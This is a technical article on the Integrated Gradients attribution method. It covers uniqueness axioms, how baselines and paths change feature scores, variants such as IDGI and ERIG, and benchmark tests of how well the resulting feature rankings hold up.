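A stronger symmetry axiom does not single out Integrated Gradients either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn required that, when a function is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline swaps their scores. They found another path method that satisfies this. It uses an L-shaped path for one particular pair of baseline and input, the mirror-image path for the swapped pair, and the straight line everywhere else.

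### How the Shapley value differs

The 2017 theorem covers only methods that follow a single path. An average over several paths can also satisfy all six axioms. The best-known example is the Shapley value, which averages over all the orders in which features can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their input values. With n features there are n! orders, and each corresponds to a monotone path.

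Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change in output to x₁. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. In either order, the first switch has no effect because the other feature is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1, so each feature scores ½.

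Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients identifies the feature that limits the output as both grow in proportion. The Shapley value reflects that neither feature can raise the output without the other.

This example also shows that Integrated Gradients can be unstable. Changing the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) moves the entire attribution from x₁ to x₂, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½ in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that when a network has kinks, there may be no limit on how quickly its Integrated Gradients scores change with the input. The scores do change at a limited rate if the network's slopes do.

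In practice, the choice between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value often depends on how much computation each needs. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 features, and switching them from baseline to input one at a time, in just one order, takes about 10,000 calls to the network. Integrated Gradients usually needs far fewer calls in total. Sundararajan and colleagues also raise the speculative concern that the Shapley value evaluates the network on mixtures of input and baseline that look nothing like its training data.

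Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value often agree. When a function is a sum of products and no feature repeats within a product, both methods divide each product equally among its features. So for F = 3x₁x₂, the Shapley value is also 1.5 for each feature, and it doesn't reveal the interaction either.

### Axioms that restore uniqueness

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four results that do single out Integrated Gradients. All four take the baseline as given.

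| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | Division of products by exponent, continuity of Taylor approximations |

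Affine scale invariance means that a change of units does not affect the scores. If an engineer converts a model's temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, temperature should keep the same score. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. For any baseline and input, we can choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. These features then have matching values, so symmetry preservation forces them to move together along a straight line. The line stays straight when we convert back to the original units.

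This result still considers only single paths, so it excludes averages over paths, such as the Shapley value, by assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this restriction by noting that a single path takes less computation. The other results don't need the restriction, but they use less familiar axioms.

Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ and an input of (1, 3), the output is 64, and Integrated Gradients divides it into 16 and 48. The Shapley value divides it into 19 and 45, which violates the axiom. Proportionality is appealing if the features are dollars that different people put into the same investment. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining machine learning models.

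Symmetric monotonicity compares features across functions. If F rises at least as fast with feature i as G does with feature j everywhere between the baseline and the input, then feature i must score at least as much in F, per unit of change, as feature j does in G. Equal slopes must therefore lead to equal scores per unit. The slope of x₁²x₂ with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, and so is the slope of 2x₁x₂x₃ with respect to x₃. If all the features go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 in both cases, whereas the Shapley value gives ½ for the first and 2/3 for the second. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks.

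The result in the last row of the table relies on the rule that each feature's share of a product is proportional to its exponent. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, which they consider equitable, and the Shapley value gives it half, which they consider naive. The result also requires that the scores for increasingly accurate polynomial approximations of a function approach the function's own scores. It nearly assumes its conclusion, because it starts from Integrated Gradients' own rule for dividing products.

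The theorems are therefore most useful for deciding when the method is appropriate. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and expect other reasonable axioms to favour other methods in other contexts. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### Changing the coordinates

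*Interpretability*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes another axiom for features inside a network. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly the activations in one layer influence those in the next. They argue that a hidden layer has no obviously correct set of coordinates, because its activations form a vector that we can describe using any set of perpendicular axes.

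Their axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, concerns coordinate systems in which one axis points along the activation vector. The coordinate on that axis should receive all the attribution because the others are zero. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the baseline is (0, 0). If we use one coordinate, u, along the vector and another, v, at right angles to it, the activations become u = 5 and v = 0, so u should receive all the attribution.

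The proof sketch uses a function that falls off quickly away from the line between baseline and activations. With two coordinates, it is

F = u × e^(−v²)

On the straight line, v is always zero, so its score is zero. On any other monotone path, v moves away from zero, which lowers the output, and later returns, which raises it. The increase is larger than the decrease because u has grown in the meantime, so v gets a positive score. If the path goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4) in the original coordinates, v scores about 3.2 out of the total of 5. No monotone path gives v a negative score, so averaging over paths can't cancel the positive scores, and only the straight line satisfies the axiom.

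The sketch relies on Friedman's theorem to rule out everything except averages of monotone paths, so for neural networks it also needs an axiom like non-decreasing positivity. It also assumes that the path stays the same when the coordinates change. If we instead recalculated the Shapley value in the new coordinates, it too would attribute everything to u, because v is zero in both the baseline and the input. The advantage of Integrated Gradients is that its straight-line path is the same in any coordinates, while the Shapley value's paths run parallel to the axes and change with them.

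That advantage matters most for hidden layers. The argument is weaker for features that already have a clear meaning, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, because mixing them into two new coordinates would rarely make sense.

In the comments on the post, one reader questioned whether completeness is worth requiring and doubted that any sensible method could achieve it. The reply was that completeness keeps the scores properly normalised, and that scores without such a bound hardly count as attributions. The reply also expressed some uncertainty and pointed out that the post's title calls the method only "decent".

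Completeness is useful when people need shares of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer might want to know how much each factor added to the price. The objection is stronger when the aim is to find out which features the network depends on. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2 although the output is 1. These effects violate completeness, but they correctly describe the result of removing each feature on its own.

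### What the axioms leave out

None of these axioms guarantees that the order of the scores matches the effect of removing each feature or the feature's role in interactions. Sensitivity (a) keeps an important feature from scoring zero only when no other feature differs from the baseline, and in practice many features usually differ at once.

The function F = min(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃ shows how large the mismatch can be. With a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3, 1), the output is 1.1.

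| Feature | Integrated Gradients score | Drop in output if the feature is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing x₂ lowers the output ten times as much as removing x₃, but x₂ ranks last. An analyst who kept the top two features would keep x₁ and x₃, which do not interact, and drop x₂, whose interaction with x₁ produces 1 of the 1.1 total output.

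## How much do the baseline and the path change the scores?

Changing the baseline can reverse the order of two features even when the network, the input and the output stay the same. Changing the path can do this too, but only if the features interact. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the usual black-image baseline and straight-line path, but they have rarely measured how much these alternatives change the ranking.

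### Features at their baseline value

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient along the path by the feature's change from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, however large its gradient is. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

For example, suppose a network detects a dark pixel next to a bright one by computing F = (1 − x₁)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1. For the input (0, 1), the output is 1.

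| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of the dark pixel, x₁ | Score of the bright pixel, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The black baseline ranks the bright pixel first, and the white baseline ranks the dark pixel first. The output depends on both pixels, since fully brightening x₁ or fully darkening x₂ would reduce it to 0. Completeness holds in every row, so it doesn't favor any baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero, but the black and white baselines both pass that check.

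The same thing happens in models of physical systems. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection. The state circles one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, tiny changes in two of the variables determine which lobe comes next, and the plain gradients were largest there. Integrated Gradients, with the average state as its baseline, gave all three variables little importance in that region.

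Higgs and colleagues consider a low score near the average appropriate, because a variable with an average value does little to move the forecast away from the average forecast. But an analyst who used these scores to find where the forecast is most sensitive would get the wrong answer.

### The question behind each baseline

Since the scores divide F(x) − F(x'), they always explain a comparison. Choosing a baseline means choosing what to compare the input with.

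| Baseline | Question the scores answer | Features that score near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Why does the output differ from the output for an input of zeros? | Those with values near zero |
| Mean | Why does it differ from the output for an average input? | Those with average values |
| Blurred copy | What did the fine detail in the picture contribute? | Pixels in smooth areas |
| Random noise | What did the structure of the input contribute, compared with random values? | Those that happen to match the noise |
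| Samples of real data | Why does it differ from the average output for real examples? | Those whose scores cancel across the samples |

The first two baselines are often the same, because analysts usually standardise tabular data by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes the new mean zero. A mean can also be unrealistic, as Higgs and colleagues note that the average of many weather states may be a state the atmosphere never reaches.

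They also describe a climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) that shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The network estimates the global mean temperature from a temperature map. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they are high across the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explain only why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and are small everywhere. All three baselines are defensible, and the top regions differ because each baseline sets a different comparison.

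Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that researchers often forget that attributions are relative to a baseline. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures and draws boxes around them. Given a completely black picture, DETR still returns boxes and class scores. If the right edge of a box is at pixel 300 for the real picture and pixel 200 for the black one, Integrated Gradients explains the 100-pixel difference, not the position itself.

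For this reason, Cui and Fan reject the advice to look for a baseline with an output near zero. Few inputs would bring both the class score and all the box coordinates to zero. They would let the analyst choose any baseline, provided the analyst presents the scores as explaining the difference. For a layer inside the network, they use the activations that the input baseline produces there, because a layer full of zeros might not correspond to any input.

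Their proposed measure of quality is less convincing. They would judge an explanation by its completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. This gap measures how accurately the integral was computed. In the two-pixel example, the black and white baselines both have a gap of zero but give opposite rankings. In their tests on 1,194 photographs, the average gap for DETR's class probability was 0.27 when they attributed it to features from an early part of the network and 0.03 for features from a later part. All of the tests used a black baseline, and none compared rankings.

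### Expected gradients

Instead of choosing one baseline, an analyst can average over many. Expected gradients, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, draws the baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = the average of IGᵢ(x; x') over baselines x' from the data

Using 100 baselines with 50 steps each would take 5,000 gradients. The usual shortcut draws a new baseline for every gradient and a new point on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies feature i's gradient there by xᵢ − x'ᵢ and averages the results. This spreads a fixed number of gradients over many baselines but adds some sampling error.

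Averaging the scores over several baselines preserves a modified form of completeness, in which the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. It also preserves linearity and the rule that unused features score zero.

In the two-pixel example, averaging over the black and white baselines gives each pixel ½, which is a better description of a network that needs both. Averaging can also help with "exclusive or", where Integrated Gradients gives both features zero if the baseline has both of them off. Suppose the data contains all four combinations of on and off equally often, and the input has both features on. The scores are then:

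| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ on | 0 | −1 |
| Only x₂ on | −1 | 0 |
| Both on | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The two features now have scores that a ranking by absolute size can pick up.

In a linear model, expected gradients still gives a score of zero to any feature with an average value, because it multiplies each feature's coefficient by its difference from the mean, exactly as a mean baseline would. The analyst also still has to choose the baseline data, and a patient's scores mean something different when the comparison is with healthy people rather than with all patients.

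### How far the ranking moves in practice

Šarčević and Frid (2026) compared rankings directly in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained networks to distinguish people with major depression from healthy people using EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 140 adults, half of them patients, with 19 electrodes each. The researchers split the participants into five groups and trained five networks, testing each on the group left out of its training.

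One study calculated Integrated Gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified two-second segments, first with a baseline of all zeros and then with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. It ranked the electrodes by their absolute scores, averaged over time, people and networks.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They describe the values as consistently high for all five networks, and the top one, three and five electrodes also changed little. However, they describe the baselines inconsistently, as Gaussian noise in the methods section and as specific to each subject in the results section.

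The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the two baselines were similar to begin with. The researchers had standardised the recordings, so zero was roughly the average signal, and the noise varied around the same average. The final ranking also averages scores over thousands of segments, which can hide large changes in any one segment's scores. The study supports using either baseline to rank electrodes overall, but not to explain a single diagnosis.

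Šarčević and Frid also calculated DeepSHAP scores, which approximate Shapley values by comparing each input with a set of reference examples, here 40 training segments. The DeepSHAP ranking had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, including Integrated Gradients. A tau of 0.4 means that two rankings put about three in ten pairs in the opposite order. By contrast, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, had a tau of 0.93.

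The reference examples may explain part of the gap. According to Higgs and colleagues, earlier regression studies found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP methods gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline. But DeepSHAP also passes credit through the network differently, and the EEG study changed both the baseline and the attribution method. Running Integrated Gradients with zero baselines and then with real recordings as baselines would separate the two causes.

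### Where the path matters and where it goes wrong

The path affects the scores only when features interact. If a function is a sum of one-feature functions, the slope for each feature depends only on that feature's own value, so its score is the same for every path. For x₁x₂, a path that raises one feature before the other gives the whole product to the feature raised second.

The straight line is a reasonable way to divide simple interactions, but it causes three problems in deep networks.

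If a network's score levels off by the time the image reaches a fifth of full brightness, as it did for most of the photographs in the 2016 preprint, about 160 of 200 equally spaced steps fall where the score hardly changes. The slopes for individual features can still be nonzero there, because the score stays constant as long as the features' contributions cancel. One feature can keep gaining credit while another loses the same amount.

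In a deep network, gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Averaging them along the path removes some of this noise, but not all of it. The formula then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, so any remaining noise grows with that change. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore have noisier scores than dark ones, other things being equal.

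The points between the baseline and the input may not resemble anything in the training data. The midpoint between two word embeddings usually doesn't correspond to a word, and an average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Realistic baselines don't solve this problem because a line between two physically possible states can pass through impossible ones, as Higgs and colleagues note.

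If x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1 in every training example, the functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ make identical predictions on the training data. But with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), their scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The ranking therefore depends on how the network behaves where it had no training data.

### Putting more weight on some parts of the line

One way to address noise is to keep the straight line but change the weight given to each part of it. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) does this by averaging the scores over baselines placed at random points on the line between the original baseline and the input.

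This sounds expensive, but they prove that it needs only one integral:

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα

G(α) is the probability that the random baseline lies before α. It weights the slope at α because only paths that start before α pass through it. If every position is equally likely, G(α) = α, so slopes near the original baseline get almost no weight and slopes near the input get almost full weight. The calculation takes as many gradients as Integrated Gradients does.

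The method still satisfies linearity, implementation invariance and symmetry, but not the usual form of completeness. Its scores add up to F(x) minus the average output at the random baselines.

Kamalov and colleagues proved that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the scores to a third if the noise in the slopes is independent from point to point. They confirmed this on three functions of three variables, one linear, one quadratic and one S-shaped. They added random noise to the slopes in 1,000 trials per function, and the variance fell to between 33% and 34%. They did not test a trained network or a ranking.

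The benefit is less clear for a ranking, which depends on the noise relative to the differences between scores. If a feature has a constant slope, its score falls by half, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former size, so the noise relative to the score rises by about 15%. For each feature in a product of two, the score falls only to two-thirds, so the relative noise falls by about 13%.

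The weighting can also change the order without any noise. Take F = x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Path-sampled, uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

The interacting features move ahead of x₃ because their slopes grow towards the end of the line, where the weights are largest. Saturation lowers the scores because the slopes are largest near the start, where the weights are small. If the output rises steadily over the first fifth of the line and then stays flat, the path-sampled scores add up to only a tenth of the total change. On a saturated image classifier, this method would therefore miss most of the signal, because most of the weight falls on the flat part of the line.

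### Taking a different path

Guided Integrated Gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to avoid noisy regions by moving the features at different times. It works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and calculate the slope for every feature.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, find those with the smallest slopes in absolute size.
3. Move those features towards their input values, and credit each with its slope times its movement.
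4. Recalculate the slopes and repeat until every feature has arrived.

The result is still a path from the baseline to the input, so completeness holds, and unused features still score zero. Linearity no longer holds, because the path depends on the function, and the path for a sum of two networks can differ from the path for either network alone.

The choice of path can greatly change the scores of interacting features. For F = x₁ + x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. Guided Integrated Gradients moves x₂ first because its slope is zero at the start. That slope stays at zero while x₁ is still 0, so x₂ gets a score of 0. When x₁ then moves, its slope is 2, and it gets the full output of 2. A feature that works only by amplifying another can therefore drop to the bottom of the ranking.

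Blur Integrated Gradients (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it, adding up the gradients along the way. A blurred photograph looks more like a real photograph than a dimmed one, and a black pixel can receive attribution because its blurred value is usually not black.

The path depends on the picture but not on the network, so the method keeps linearity as well as completeness. It does not keep symmetry, because each pixel is mixed with its own neighbours, and two pixels with the same blurred and final values can therefore take different routes between them. The path need not be monotone either, since a dark pixel beside a bright patch may become brighter before it becomes dark. Blurring requires neighbours, so the method has no obvious counterpart for table columns or the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

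Sarpong and Commey mention that a generative model could define the path instead. This could keep the intermediate inputs realistic, but the scores would then also depend on the generative model.

### Dividing each step differently

Yang, Wang and Bilgic proposed Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) in 2023 as another way to deal with flat stretches. IDGI keeps the points on the path but changes how each step's effect is divided, giving each feature a share of the change in output proportional to its squared slope.

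IDGI squares the slopes for a geometric reason. The shortest step that produces a small change in output follows the gradient, and steps at right angles to the gradient have almost no effect on the output. IDGI therefore replaces the actual step with one along the gradient that changes the output by the same amount. In that step, each feature changes in proportion to its slope, so multiplying the change by the slope gives a value proportional to the slope squared. If the output does not change during a step, each feature's attribution from that step is zero.

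Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, build on this approach. Their method, ERIG, uses the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives almost all the credit to the features with the steepest slopes, and a high one divides it almost equally. Myana and colleagues derive the formula by looking for the most even set of weights that still keeps the weighted average of the squared slopes above a chosen level. In most of their experiments, τ is 3.

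Both methods satisfy completeness, because the weights at each step add up to 1. Both give up linearity, and a linear model shows the consequences. Here F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, a third feature has no effect, and all three go from 0 to 1:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| IDGI | 3.46 | 1.54 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 4.04 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

ERIG also violates sensitivity (b), the rule that unused features score zero. A slope of zero still gets a weight, because exp(0) is 1. In a picture with thousands of pixels, these small shares can add up to much of the total.

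Neither formula contains the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Black pixels can therefore receive attribution under a black baseline, but so can a feature that did not change. If x₂ were already 1 in the baseline of the linear example, the output would rise by 3, entirely because of x₁, and IDGI would still attribute 92% of that rise to x₂.

Without the factor, IDGI also violates affine scale invariance, which matters for tables, where columns have different units. Suppose a model adds 50 bicycle rentals per degree Celsius and 40 per unit of some other feature. IDGI ranks temperature first. If temperature is measured in Fahrenheit instead, its slope falls to about 28, and IDGI ranks the other feature first. The problem matters less for images because their pixels usually share a scale.

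### Tests on image networks

Myana and colleagues compared the four methods with Integrated Gradients on six image networks, using 200 steps and a black baseline. Two of their tests depend only on the order of the scores. The insertion test restores pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly confidence falls. A third test measures how well the highlighted pixels overlap with the outline of the object, which is closer to judging how a heatmap looks.

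The table gives averages over the six networks. The time is for one step on ResNet101, a standard image classifier.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.059 | 1.6 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.039 | 31.7 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.060 | 9.4 |
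| IDGI | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.014 | 1.9 |
| ERIG | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.134 | 2.0 |

Changing the path did not help much. Guided Integrated Gradients did worse than the straight line in the deletion test on all six networks, and each of its steps took about twenty times as long because each step depends on the result of the one before. Blur Integrated Gradients was about as good as the straight line but six times slower.

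Changing how each step is divided helped more. IDGI scored better than Integrated Gradients on both ranking tests for every network. ERIG and IDGI scored almost the same, and nearly all of ERIG's lead in the insertion test came from one network, MobileNetV4.

ERIG's clearest advantage is stability. When Myana and colleagues added small random changes to pictures, the largest shift in ResNet101's scores was about 0.0001 for ERIG, 0.01 for IDGI and 0.69 for Integrated Gradients. But these are absolute shifts, and ERIG's individual scores are tiny because it spreads the output over so many pixels. ERIG is still more stable on a measure that adjusts for the size of the scores, at 1.1 against 30 for Integrated Gradients. However, spreading the scores evenly improves the result on that measure too, and giving every pixel the same share would be even more stable but produce no ranking. Myana and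 colleagues acknowledge that high temperatures make informative and uninformative features harder to tell apart.

The improvement in the ranking tests may have little to do with noise. IDGI and ERIG square the slopes, so a pixel that pushes the output down at some point on the path counts as much as one that pushes it up. Myana and colleagues tried a version of ERIG that differs only in restoring the sign of each slope. Its average insertion score fell to 0.38 and its deletion score rose to 0.74, both worse than with plain Integrated Gradients. Its overlap with the object rose to 0.22, the best of any method they tried.

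So a heatmap that traces the object better is poor evidence of a better feature ranking, and it should carry little weight in choosing a method for feature selection. The signed version of ERIG had the best overlap and the worst deletion score, while IDGI had the worst overlap and one of the two best deletion scores.

Myana and colleagues also tried twelve alternative baselines for ERIG on two of the networks. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, five solid colours gave almost identical results, with insertion scores of 0.59 and deletion scores of 0.54. A baseline made by shuffling blocks of the picture was worse, with an insertion score of 0.55 and a deletion score of 0.66. Gaussian noise barely changed the insertion and deletion scores but cut the overlap with the object from 0.13 to 0.03, whereas on ResNet101 it left the overlap almost unchanged.

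These results probably understate the effect of the baseline on Integrated Gradients. In ERIG, the baseline affects only the path, but in Integrated Gradients it also sets the factor that multiplies every slope. Similar test scores also do not prove that the rankings were similar, since different rankings can score equally well.

Another test uses FunnyBirds, a set of artificial pictures of birds assembled from separate parts such as beaks and wings. It deletes one part at a time and compares the order of the parts by score with their order by how much the output drops. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over three networks, it was 0.38 for ERIG, 0.31 for IDGI, 0.27 for Integrated Gradients, 0.15 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for Guided Integrated Gradients. Even the best of the five rankings was therefore only loosely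 related to the effects of removing single parts. The test did not remove parts in pairs, which would be necessary to detect interactions.

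## How reliable is the ranking of features?

An Integrated Gradients ranking can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. An analyst may want it to match the effect of ablating each feature, to put features known to matter near the top, or to stay the same after retraining or a small change to the input. In recent tests, the rankings were good at identifying features with strong, simple effects, but they only loosely matched the effects of changing single features and varied moderately between training runs.

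| Question | Usual test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking match the effects of ablation? | Replace features with reference values and measure the change in output. | The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. |
| Does it find features known to matter? | Plant features with known effects and count how many reach the top. | The network may not have learned those effects. |
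| Is it stable? | Retrain the network or slightly change the input, then compare rankings. | A ranking can be stable and wrong. |

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test ablates each feature on its own and compares the order of the effects with the order of the scores. The result depends on the value that replaces the ablated feature as much as on the baseline. For example, suppose F = x₁ + x₂, with an input of (5, 2) and a baseline of (5, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 0 and 2, but setting each one to zero separately lowers the output by 5 and 2. The two orders disagree even though the model is linear, because the ablation changes x₁ to 0 while the baseline keeps it at 5.

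Ablation can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data. If an analyst blacks out part of a photograph and the network's confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of those pixels or the unfamiliar black patch. When researchers ablate a unit inside a language model, they often replace its value with the one it had on a similar sentence. Each value is then realistic, although the combination may still be one that never occurred in training.

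In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested rankings of sparse-autoencoder latents. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small and used an autoencoder to express the activity at one layer as 32,768 latents. They then trained a probe, a small network that tells positive from negative reviews, on 116 of those latents and scored each latent's contribution to the probe's output. To measure each latent's actual effect, they steered GPT-2 by raising one latent at a time at the last token, and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

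The table shows rank correlations across the 116 latents. A value of 1 means the scores and the effects have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Size of score and size of effect | Signed score and signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's change from the baseline by its slope at the input alone. Only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They are close to the 0.27 that Myana and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients when they deleted parts of artificial birds. When Xie and Al-Moubayed raised the latents at every token, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to 0.15 and was no longer significant. In a separate set of ablations on 20 randomly chosen latents, it was 0.11,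 but 20 latents are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The methods' rankings matched each other much more closely than they matched the measured effects. The correlation was 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, and 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, since methods built on similar calculations can share errors.

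The study is a harsh test of Integrated Gradients, though, because it scores latents by their effect on the probe but measures the effects of steering on GPT-2. The probe may use latents that help classify a review but have little influence on GPT-2's next word. Steering also adds to a latent whether or not it was active, whereas Integrated Gradients scores the latent's departure from an average. These differences may explain some of the mismatch, and changing the latents in the probe's own input would show how much.

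### Keeping the top features and replacing the rest

Analysts usually rank features to select a set, so another kind of test keeps the top k features and replaces the rest. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Matryoshka Attribution*, using a public benchmark with 12 combinations of language models and tasks. The features were whole components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. For each ranking, they kept the highest-ranked components, from 0.1% to 100% of the total, and replaced the other components' activations with those from a contrasting input.

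The score is the share of the model's normal preference for the right answer that remains, averaged over the values of k. It can exceed 1 because removing components that work against the right answer makes the preference stronger than normal.

| Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.29 |
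| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 1.28 |
| Replacing one component at a time | 1.14 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Integrated Gradients ranked features much better than a single gradient, but only with enough steps. In a validation run, a small Qwen model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The ranking scored 0.25 with 5 steps, about as bad as a random order, and 1.37 with 10. Going from 10 to 30 steps made almost no difference.

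In the benchmark results for Llama 3.1 that Arora and colleagues reported in their earlier study of neurons, Integrated Gradients ranked components only slightly better than a single gradient did. Its error score was 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the single gradient and 0.74 for a random order. The number of steps may also explain this small difference, because the benchmark's published version of Integrated Gradients performed about as well as the 5-step version in the later study.

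More surprisingly, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than a ranking based on actual interventions, which measured the effect of replacing one component in an otherwise normal run. The reverse test, restoring one component while all the others stayed replaced, produced a ranking no better than random. The same problem arises with a function such as 3x₁x₂, where switching on either feature alone does nothing. The effect of changing one feature therefore isn't always the best guide to which features to keep together.

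Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking so that the top components preserve the model's answer. At each training step, it picks a random k, softly keeps the top k components, and adjusts the scores towards that goal. With a standard optimiser and equal starting scores, the first step gives, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients that weights the middle of the path most. Later steps improve on this first ranking by measuring each component's slope with low-ranked components mostly replaced.

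Matryoshka attribution's advantage over Integrated Gradients depends on what the analyst wants. Matryoshka attribution and Integrated Gradients with 10 steps both scored about 0.47 on a measure that gives more weight to small sets and counts only how often the right answer stays ahead. So Integrated Gradients was about as good at finding a small set of components that still gives the right answer, but worse at ordering the remaining components.

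Arora and colleagues ran a finer test, on single neurons. Using a subject–verb agreement task, they compared Integrated Gradients with RelP, which treats some of the network's nonlinear operations as constants and needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons selected by RelP's ranking reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly. Integrated Gradients used ten passes and needed more neurons to match that result.

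### Removing features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining as a way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They ranked the pixels in every image, replaced the top-ranked ones with an average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should mean the replaced pixels carried useful information.

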